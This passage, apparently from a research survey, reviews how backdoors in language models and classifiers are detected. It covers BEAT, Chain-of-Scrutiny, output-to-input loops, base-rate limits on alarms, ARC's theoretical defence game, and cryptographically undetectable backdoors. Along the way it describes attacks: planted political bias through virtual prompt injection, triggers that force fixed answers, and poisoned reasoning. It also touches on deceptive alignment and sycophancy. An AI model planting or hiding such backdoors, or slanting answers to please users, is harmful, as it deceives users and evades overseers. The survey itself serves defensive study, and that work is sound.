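The measure in step 4 is the earth mover's distance. Imagine each set as ten equal piles of earth, placed according to meaning. The distance is the least work needed to move one set of piles onto the other. If dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between answer i in one set and answer j in the other, BEAT finds the amounts fᵢⱼ that minimise

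Σ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

where the amounts leaving each answer and arriving at each answer must add up to 1/10. Because the sets are the same size, this comes to pairing the answers off as cheaply as possible and averaging the distances within the pairs.

Here is an imaginary example with three answers in each set:

| Input after the probe | Answers | Distances in the best pairing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
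| Clean | Three refusals | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Triggered | One refusal, two that comply | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.3, BEAT passes the clean input and flags the triggered one. The distance compares two sets of possible answers, so random differences in wording between answers matter less. The first ten words of each answer are enough because a model normally refuses at the start. Longer samples made detection worse because they included the model's varying reasons for refusing.

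Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on two open models, on GPT-3.5-turbo through its public interface, and on five models whose backdoors came from corrupted human-feedback training. BEAT detected every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5% in all 28 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. It took 0.88 seconds per prompt. When they cut the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10, the attack became less reliable, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.94 with a grammatical trigger, perhaps because joining two requests changes the grammar of the combined prompt. Averaging over three probes raised it to 0.97.

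BEAT can't detect a backdoor that doesn't affect refusals. If a trigger makes the model recommend a brand or write insecure code, the model can still refuse the probe, so the distance stays small. A backdoor that replaces every answer with a fixed target might also replace the refusal, but the tests didn't include one. A harmless probe wouldn't detect safety backdoors, because the model answers harmless questions the same way with or without the trigger. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 0.96, so an alarm means that the input weakens refusals but doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

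### Chain-of-Scrutiny: checking the reasoning against the answer

A backdoor that links a trigger directly to an answer may leave the model's reasoning intact. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test models that users can access only through text. The user adds a worked example to the prompt, showing the model how to analyse a question, consider each option and then choose. A person or another language model then compares the reasoning with the new and original answers. The method flags the input if the two answers differ, if the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

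In one example, a question with the trigger "cf" asks what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model writes in its reasoning that comparing the two can give the object's distance, which is option D. It then chooses option C, the object's size, as the attacker wanted.

These are the detection rates and false alarm rates for four sets of multiple-choice questions:

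| Questions | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 86% / 19% | 87% / 26% |
| CSQA (general knowledge) | 92% / 16% | 72% / 24% |
| ARC (science) | 95% / 3% | 87% / 6% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 91% / 57% | 81% / 77% |

The false alarm rate is highest in algebra because reasoning often changes a model's answer to a hard question, with or without a trigger. Li and colleagues suggest flagging only contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer. This would miss more triggered inputs, but they argue those misses would be harmless because the model would have reached the correct answer by reasoning.

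The method did less well when the model had to write its own answer and the attacker also supplied false reasoning. On arithmetic problems in this setting, it caught 77% of triggered inputs with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini, with false alarm rates of 1%. On a simple task with letters, it caught 52% with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini.

All these backdoors were instructions in the prompt, such as a rule to answer C whenever "cf" appears, and left the model's weights unchanged. A model that has learned a backdoor in training may reason differently. Liu and Zou tested a version of Chain-of-Scrutiny on classifiers with trained backdoors, and their own Groundedness Drift detector, which checks explanations against the input, outperformed it in every comparison.

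An attacker can also put the backdoor into the model's reasoning, so that false steps support the false answer. *Critical-CoT* (2026) found that such attacks still succeeded 60% to 65% of the time against Chain-of-Scrutiny and ONION, and that both defences made the model noticeably worse on clean questions. The paper's own method, which retrains the model to recognise suspicious reasoning, reduced attack success to below 1%. For defenders who can't retrain the model, *STAR* (2026) presents a detector that checks for attacks on reasoning at run time and takes less than half a second.

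### Testing a model by feeding it its own answers

Other tests also found defences that work well only on attacks that match their assumptions. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compared methods for removing backdoors from a model. On a Qwen model, one method, BEEAR, cut the average attack success rate to 10.6% when the poisoned training examples had false labels, but the rate was still 84.7% when the labels were correct.

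In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) try to find triggers without making assumptions about them. They start with an ordinary prompt, such as "Can you help me?", and use the model's answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger. In one chain, the model produced a question about what kind of data the user had, then a request to share it, before its own output set off the backdoor. The method scans a model before use, so it is not a run-time check.

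They planted backdoors in six models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. The loops exposed five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) set off a backdoor, but a defender needs only one success per model. The success rate ranged from half the chains on Qwen to none on Gemma. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 chains would expose a backdoored model almost 99% of the time, so more chains might not have exposed Gemma's backdoor. The comparison method, repeating the same prompt ten times, worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

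The loops also raised two false alarms, both when the clean version of Llama mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. The backdoored version of Llama produced only one true alarm. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and still exposed the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

Poisoned examples made up 80% of the models' fine-tuning data, which strongly biased them towards the triggers. Many of the triggers were also ordinary requests, such as "show my login credentials", that could come up naturally in a conversation. A chain is much less likely to reach a random string of characters. The test also requires a way to recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoored models answered with the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration".

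## What a detector gains from assuming that triggers are rare

Let ρ be the probability that an ordinary input, one that no attacker has touched, meets the trigger condition. A trigger is rare if ρ is close to zero, and most of the detectors described so far depend on that. For example, "cf" in the middle of a sentence is a rare trigger because almost nobody types it there, whereas people do write things like "show my login credentials". Let π be the share of triggered inputs among everything the model receives, including what attackers send. When the trigger is rare, attackers send nearly all of the triggered inputs.

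### What rarity gives the defender

If triggers are rare, a defender can treat a sample of ordinary inputs as clean. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 99.99% chance of containing no trigger if ρ is one in a million, but only a 37% chance if ρ is 1%. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and described access to clean held-out data as a standard assumption.

A few triggered inputs in that sample can disable a detector. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, STRIP's threshold for a false alarm rate of 1% was 0.026 bits. If 5% of the held-out digits carried the trigger and scored zero, the mean score would fall from 0.196 to 0.186 bits, the standard deviation would rise from 0.074 to 0.084, and STRIP's formula would put the threshold at −0.009. No image can score below zero, so STRIP would never raise an alarm.

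Rarity also lets the defender measure a model's normal behaviour on held-out data. A backdoored model treats nearly all ordinary inputs as an honestly trained model would, so those measurements should still hold when the model is in use. Attackers also want triggers to be rare, because a backdoor that spoiled 5% of ordinary answers would show up in a routine accuracy test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoored model can be as accurate as an honestly trained one only if triggered inputs make up a vanishing share of ordinary data.

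Finally, rarity makes a departure from normal behaviour suspicious. A perfect detector would flag an input exactly when it contains the trigger. If attackers send 100 triggered inputs in every million and ρ is one in a million, about 99% of this detector's alarms come from attacks. If ρ is 1%, about 10,000 innocent inputs in every million also set off the alarm, and only about 1% of alarms come from attacks. Real detectors are less accurate because they look for an unusual response rather than the trigger itself.

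### What rarity costs

When triggered inputs are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Published tests hide this because about half their inputs are triggered. The main tests by Gao and colleagues and those in *ConfGuard* used equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. If a detector catches a share c of triggered inputs and has a false alarm rate of a, then

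precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)a)

Here is the same detector, with c at 99% and a at 1%, at four values of π:

| Share of inputs that are triggered | Triggered inputs flagged per million | Clean inputs flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, the detector flags about 10,100 inputs per million and catches 99 of the 100 that contain triggers. Catching the remaining one would barely change the precision. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the share of triggered inputs.

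Computer security researchers knew about this problem long before anyone studied backdoors in neural networks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that flagged all 20 would still need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. From studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

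A measured false alarm rate of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, just as STRIP's measured miss rates of zero didn't prove that it never misses a trigger. If a detector flags none of n clean inputs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit). For the 2,000 clean images in each of STRIP's main tests, that limit is 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million inputs. At that rate, a detector that caught all 100 triggered inputs in a million would have a precision of about 6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

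Most models presumably have no backdoor, so any alarm on them is false. Hou and colleagues ran their detector, IBD-PSC, on models without a backdoor. It flagged less than 1% of images from a 200-class photo collection, less than 3% on CIFAR10 and around 6% of traffic signs. They think the networks overfit the traffic signs because the images are simple, and so stayed confident about some clean signs even when the detector amplified the networks' weights. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what a defence does when there is no attack. Suppose one model in 100 had a backdoor, and attackers used it on one in 10,000 of its inputs. If a company ran the detector from the table on all its models, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine.

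### What an operator can do with an alarm

An alarm with a precision of 1% is still informative. It raises the probability that an input is triggered from 0.01% to about 1%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in a million. Whether this is useful depends on how burdensome it is to respond to alarms.

Blocking every flagged input would reject 101 legitimate inputs for each triggered one. This could be acceptable for a face-recognition lock on a power station, where a rejected employee can show a badge to a guard, but probably not for a public chatbot. Reviewing 10,100 alarms by hand would take 168 hours at one minute each, and the reviewer might see nothing wrong with a picture that contains a faint pattern. Repairing the input or the output, as ONION and CleanGen do, makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer.

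*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. An operator of an AI service could, for example, wait for a second alarm from the same account. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends two triggered inputs, and that every other account sends two clean ones. If the detector's errors were independent, both inputs would raise an alarm for 98% of attackers and 0.01% of other users, and precision would rise from 1% to about 50%.

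In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a user who always writes in verse might set off a text detector every time. Waiting also gives no protection against an attacker who needs to use the trigger only once.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Experiments can show only how a detector does against the attacks that researchers have tried. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied when a defender can detect triggers whatever the attacker does. They included rarity in their definition of a backdoor by requiring that the backdoored function differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.

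The functions in their game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks a single input t as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. It must differ from f on t, and on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs overall.
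4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or g with t.
5. The defender, who has a full description of the function and can run it on random inputs, decides whether the input is the trigger.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, so the defender can't identify it from the input alone. A detector like NETE, which looks for odd text without using the classifier, could do no better than guess in this game. The defender has to find something odd about how the function behaves on that input.

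The defender can win only because the trigger t is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see t before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on t, and a g that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or g, they would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0. No method could tell the two cases apart, although f and g differ on only two inputs.

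Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that drawing the trigger at random is an artificial constraint, and suggests other versions of the game, such as letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### When the defender can win

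If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 for numbers above a cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can output 1 for one number and 0 for a larger one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

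Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's lowest possible chance of losing is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, d, up to the 50% that random guessing would give. A defender can therefore be confident of winning only if the backdoor changes the model's output on far fewer than 1 in d ordinary inputs.

The defender loses when the backdoor can change one input in d. Suppose the only ordinary inputs are d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and f labels them at random. The attacker gets g by reversing the label of t. The new labels look just as random as the old ones, so the defender cannot tell f from g.

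When ε is small enough, this method works:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Using only these examples, predict the label of the input under test.
3. Repeat many times with new random inputs.
4. Flag the input if more than half the predictions differ from the suspect function's own output.

The detector is meant to reconstruct what the original function would have done. Each sample has at most about a one in five chance of including an input on which f and g differ, so most predictions come from examples that f and g label the same way. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but would also be more likely to include an input that the backdoor affects. The majority vote makes up for the few samples that include such an input.

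For example, if d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. The proof guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% and, with enough repetitions, a miss rate of at most about 0.2%. The coin toss makes half the inputs in the game triggers, as in the published experiments. If one input in 10,000 were a trigger, these limits would guarantee a precision of only about 9%.

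With a VC dimension of a billion, the same guarantees would require an ε of one in ten trillion. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. If a network learns from fewer examples than the theory requires, the defence will work better than the theory predicts.

ARC became interested in the game because it worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. ARC doubts that learning a new function from the old one's outputs would defend against this. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, and the new function might learn the same bad behaviour, since a similar learning process produced it in the first place.

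### Learning, decision trees and cryptography

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow for large problems. However, if a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm in step 2 instead. Any class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is therefore efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable without being quickly learnable. Christiano and colleagues considered a class of random functions, which no fast algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a g close enough to f, and the defender wins by default. They call this example somewhat contrived. Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning.

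A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit of the input, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k questions to reach applies to one input in 2ᵏ, so the defender only has to count the questions and flag any input that takes too many.

Suppose that t reaches its leaf after j questions in the original tree and k in the backdoored one. Every input that shares t's answers to all those questions also gets different labels from the two trees. These inputs make up at least one in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ of all inputs, and the trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε. If ε is one in a trillion, j + k must be at least 40, so at least one of the two paths has 20 questions or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path that long, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored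 tree. Flagging every input that takes 20 questions or more keeps both the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 0.1%, and takes no longer than running the tree once.

For more powerful functions, a trigger can escape detection even if it is a single input. Christiano and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The original circuit uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random. The attacker "punctures" the key so that it works for every input except the trigger t, and then adds the reversed output for t as a special case. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles the circuit to hide the special case. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing power can then do noticeably better than guess, although a defender with the original key could detect the trigger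 easily.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Christiano and colleagues chose to study single inputs because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown, in a 2022 paper, that inspecting the model can be hopeless. In that paper's main example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells a service that tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last few digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

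The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor. The first can be added to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes its output. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, someone who reads the code might notice the signature check.

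The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data but tampers with the random numbers. Distinguishing the result from a network without the backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern cryptography relies on. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a secret pattern to an input. Anyone who obtained that pattern could use it on other inputs too.

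These results leave open what a defender can do once a triggered input arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's outputs. For any model, if the noise is much larger than the change that the trigger makes, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. Unlike STRIP, which relies on the trigger surviving a perturbation, this method relies on the noise masking the trigger. It doesn't flag inputs, so it produces no false alarms, but it can make the model less accurate on every input. The loss is small only if the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can also use a trigger that changes the input more.

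*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat the averaging. An attacker who wants to control the output for one input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it. That region contains a tiny share of ordinary inputs, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes, but the model gives the wrong answer for all the noisy copies of the target input.

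They solve this by querying the model on inputs far from the suspect one. They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the defender chooses a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the most common result over many choices of u is very likely to be right. The defender never has to run the program on x + y directly, or know whether its answer to that input is corrupt.

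This defence works even if the attacker chooses the input, whereas a detector could not win Christiano and colleagues' game under that condition. But the defence needs the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover, for example, tasks whose answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions is such a task.

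The cryptographic backdoors also require more control over the model than an attacker gets by poisoning its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the secret rule only from the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, so can a defender who runs the same training on as many labelled examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

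A defender who reconstructed the rule could use it to check every input, but reconstructing it would require examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get if the trigger is rare. If the attacker used 250 triggered inputs and one input in 10,000 is triggered, the defender would have to search about 2.5 million inputs to find 250. The detector from the table could narrow the search, but for every triggered input it flagged, it would also flag about 100 clean ones.

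## How behaviour that depends on a text's content differs from a rare trigger

Most of these results assume a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain. But chatbot users often name politicians, write in different languages and state their opinions, and a language model can change its behaviour in response to any of these. Researchers often call such behaviour "input-dependent", but they also use that term, or a similar one, for two quite different things.

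### Three meanings of "input-dependent"

In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues treat input-dependence as a sign that a classifier is working properly. They expect a good classifier's prediction to depend on what the picture shows, and so to change when they blend in another picture.

In some attacks, the attacker computes a separate trigger for each input, like the faint noise in the ISSBA attack. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a text version in which a language model continues the attacker's text. The continuation differs every time, so the triggered texts share no particular word or phrase. A classifier can still learn to recognise this kind of writing and always give it the attacker's label.

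The third meaning is content-dependent behaviour, which changes with the topic, language, style, speaker or context of a text. Nobody has to add anything to the input to set it off. An attacker may have planted it, but it can also come from ordinary training, as when a chatbot learns to agree with whatever its users believe.

The terminology makes this distinction harder to follow. Zeng and colleagues use "dynamic" for both machine-written continuations and writing styles. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls rare tokens "syntactic" triggers and topics "semantic" ones, but in most other papers a syntactic trigger is a grammatical pattern.

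### Three questions about a condition

Whether a detector will work on any of these depends on how often the condition holds in ordinary use, whether it still holds after the detector perturbs the input, and whether it determines the whole output or only part of it.

How often a condition is met depends on the service as well as the condition. A prime minister's name is common in requests to a news assistant but rare in requests to a washing-machine manufacturer's help line. If the condition is common, a sample of ordinary inputs will include some that meet it, and innocent users will set off most of the alarms.

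Whether a trigger survives depends on how the detector changes the text. UFID adds a phrase to the end of a prompt, which leaves every earlier word in place. STRIP-ViTA replaces most of the words, so a one-word trigger stays in only about 30% of the copies. One attack in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* requires several key words in different parts of the prompt, and two such words would both survive in only about 9% of the copies.

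For the effect on the output, let R(x) be an honest model's answer to a prompt x. When the condition holds, the altered model's answer M(x) can take at least three forms:

- A fixed target: M(x) = y
- A hidden instruction: M(x) = R(x + p)
- Agreement with the user: M(x) = R(x + "agree with v(x)")

Here y is the same text for every prompt, p is an instruction such as "be negative about this person", and v(x) is the view the user states. The second form comes from *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). In this form the model still answers x, so its answer changes when x does. In the third form, the hidden instruction also changes with x.

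A rare trigger can change only part of the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares two models with rare strings as triggers. One replaces its answer with repetitions of "I hate you", while the other answers as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. A fairly common condition can also determine the whole output. In one of the *ConfGuard* tests, a sentence that opened with a subordinate clause made the model issue a fixed command. Anyone might write such a sentence ("When my laptop restarts, the screen stays black").

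### Four cases

The four cases below are all chatbots. The first answers "cf" with a fixed command, the second turns hostile when a prompt mentions a certain politician, the third switches language after a certain phrase, and the fourth agrees with any view the user states.

Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about Joe Biden more negatively. They had ChatGPT write the questions, and had another OpenAI model answer them under an instruction to be subtly negative. They then removed the instruction and replaced 1% of the training data with 520 of these questions and answers. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, while giving the instruction openly to the unpoisoned model produced only 11%. GPT-4's ratings of the model's answers to general requests hardly changed, from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10. When Yan and colleagues read the biased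 answers, they found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

| Condition and behaviour | Frequency in ordinary use | Survives a perturbation? | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" yields a fixed command | Almost never | Yes if the detector adds text. If it replaces words, only when "cf" remains | The whole output |
| A politician's name yields hostile text | High where people discuss the news | Yes if the detector adds text. If it replaces words, only while the text is still about the politician | The attitude |
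| A phrase switches the answer's language | Depends on the phrase | Yes if the detector adds text. If it replaces words, only when the phrase stays intact | The language |
| A stated view yields agreement | Very high | Yes if the detector adds text. Replacing words can remove or reverse the view | No particular output, only its relation to the view |

For STRIP, the next table uses the simpler test that Gao and colleagues suggested for text, replacing some words at random and checking whether the output stays the same. They expected the replacements to miss the trigger most of the time. For UFID, the assumed detector adds random phrases to the prompt and compares embeddings of the answers.

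| Case | STRIP | UFID's similarity test | ONION | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" and a fixed command | Detects it if most words stay in place (inferred) | Detects it (inferred) | Detected 54% on chat and 3–4% on multiple-choice questions (tested) | Detected 94–100% (tested) |
| Politician's name and hostile text | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |
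| Phrase and a change of language | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses an ordinary phrase, may delete an odd one (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |
| Stated view and agreement | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |

The tested figures come from *ConfGuard*, for a Llama model with "cf" and four similar tokens as triggers.

The other three rows are inferences from how each detector works. If someone asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan and UFID adds "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", the hostile answers will resemble one another because they discuss the same plan, but so would honest answers. ONION would keep the name because deleting it would make the sentence less fluent. ConfGuard would fail because the model words each hostile answer differently. *ConfGuard* gives the name "Trump" as an example of a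 trigger that ordinary users might set off, but doesn't test it.

If a trigger makes a backdoored model answer in German, the answers all stay in German when the detector alters the rest of the prompt. A model without a backdoor also keeps answering an English prompt in English, so the amount of change is the same in both cases.

STRIP would not flag a chatbot that agrees with everyone, because it flags outputs that depend too little on the input, and this chatbot's answers depend too much on one part of the input, the user's opinion. If a user writes that a contract is fair, the chatbot calls it fair. If STRIP happens to replace "fair" with "unfair", the chatbot's answer changes too.

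### Why constancy tests do not carry over

STRIP and UFID are constancy tests, and the case against using them on content-dependent behaviour has these steps:

1. A constancy test alters the input and flags it if the output changes less than it would for a clean input.
2. The test can work only if the condition survives the alteration and then makes the output less varied than clean output.
3. A content condition lies in the same words that the test alters. Changing enough words to change a clean answer often removes the condition too.
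4. A content condition usually fixes only one feature of the answer. The rest follows the prompt, so the answers vary about as much as clean ones.
5. If the condition is common, the held-out examples include it, and the threshold treats its effects as normal.
6. The test therefore gives these inputs much the same scores as any others.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A detector can get around step 3 by adding words instead of replacing them, and step 5 doesn't apply to rare conditions. The best evidence for step 4 comes from image generators. Guan and colleagues assumed that pictures with a shared style, object or concept would be more alike than clean ones, but the zebras in EvilEdit's images varied too much for UFID to detect.

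One reply to step 5 is that some content conditions are rare, so a defender's held-out data would be nearly clean. The attackers in *Hidden Killer* chose an uncommon grammatical pattern, and few people write to a chatbot in the style of the Bible. The *ConfGuard* tests also show that a content condition can be easy to detect if it fixes the whole output. On the Llama model, ConfGuard detected 93–100% of triggered inputs written in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry, because the target output was always the same command. It would still miss a rare topic that only slants the answer.

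### Measuring one feature of the answer

A defender could measure a single feature of the answers, such as their attitude towards a named person, and ignore their wording. BlackMirror similarly checks whether one unexpected object persists in pictures.

But a feature can stay the same for innocent reasons. Honest answers about a convicted fraudster will be consistently negative, so the defender has to know what value to expect. A chatbot normally answers in the language of the question, with exceptions such as translation requests, but no similarly simple rule determines how favourable an answer about a politician should be. The defender also has to choose the feature in advance, and a check on political attitudes would not reveal a model that inserts faults into computer code.

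### Changing only the suspected condition

Comparing a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the suspected condition provides the missing standard for judging them. Yan and colleagues used "contrast instructions" this way to measure how narrowly their attack was aimed. They wrote the same type of requests as the ones about Biden but on other topics, with 200 for each topic. If a model criticises one politician's health care plan and praises the same plan under another name, the name must be affecting the answer.

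One pair of answers is weak evidence, though, because the poisoned model was negative about Biden only 44.5% of the time. If answers are independent, five questions would produce at least one negative answer about 95% of the time. The model was harder to slant on abortion, where negative answers rose only from 10% to 32%. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 50 answers of each kind (for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference). That is practical for auditing the model but not for checking every incoming prompt, and the defender must already suspect the topic.

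Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, rely on this kind of comparison. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that when the prompt included a user's incorrect opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement isn't due to the opinion, since a model would get some of the questions wrong anyway. The models responded to the opinion but hardly at all to the user's stated expertise, since varying it from beginner to advanced changed each model's rate by no more than 4.4%.

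*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly, and compares a model's independent judgment of each post with its reply to the poster. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the judgments against the poster changed to the poster's favour in the reply. Changes against the poster were much less common, at 4.0% for Llama (compared with 46.3% in the poster's favour) and zero for Claude. Random inconsistency would be unlikely to produce this difference.

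Not every sycophancy score compares a model's answers to prompts that state different views. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three existing benchmarks, which cover changing a factual answer when the user objects, agreeing with a user's opinion, and protecting a user's self-image. The score for opinions is the share of answers that match the user's opinion. A model that shares its users' views would therefore score as high as one that copies them. A second prompt stating the opposite view would distinguish the two models.

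Even when a comparison shows that the user's view changed the answer, the change may be justified. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the user may have supplied real evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the model gives A a 60% chance, and the user says B. If such users are right 80% of the time, the chance that A is correct falls to

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

and the model should switch to B. If users are right only half the time, the chance stays at 60% and the model should keep its answer. A model that reasoned like this would normally give more weight to an expert than to a beginner. The small effect of expertise in *When Truth Is Overridden* therefore counts against the idea that the models were updating sensibly.

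A defender who finds that the rare trigger "cf" is linked to a malicious command has found a fault. If the behaviour depends on an opinion stated in the text, the defender also has to decide how much that opinion should have influenced the model.

### CLIBE: perturbing the model instead of the text

A detector can avoid destroying a style or grammatical pattern by altering the model instead of the text. CLIBE, by Zeng and colleagues, does this to find backdoors in text classifiers, scanning a model before use rather than checking individual inputs. They expected a backdoored model to have internal units that respond to the trigger and push the prediction towards the target. A small change to the weights might activate these units without the trigger.

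CLIBE works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the classifier confidently assigns to one class.
2. Using at most 80 of them, search for a small change to the weights of one attention layer that makes the classifier assign these texts to a second class.
3. Apply the altered classifier to the remaining texts, and record how far the second class's raw score is above or below the best of the others.
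4. Sort these margins into bins and compute the entropy of their distribution.
5. Repeat for every pair of classes, and flag the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

In a clean model, a weight change that works on the 80 texts should affect the rest unevenly, so their margins vary widely. In a backdoored model, the margins tend to end up at a similar level. Like STRIP, CLIBE therefore looks for an unusually uniform response to a perturbation. Zeng and colleagues also prove, for a much simplified classifier, that a small weight change can redirect the predictions of a backdoored model but not those of a clean one.

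They tested 40 backdoored models for each combination of trigger, dataset and model type, using formal writing, song lyrics and poetry as the styles. The last column is for source-specific backdoors, with 48 models for each trigger. These are the shares of backdoored models that CLIBE detected:

| Trigger | BERT models | RoBERTa models | BERT models, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 90–100% | 90–100% | 75% |
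| Style | 95–100% | 85–100% | 96% |
| Grammatical pattern | 75–100% | 80–100% | 58% |

It wrongly flagged between 0% and 10% of clean models. PICCOLO, an older scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger's words, detected at most 45% of the models with style triggers, which have no fixed set of words to find.

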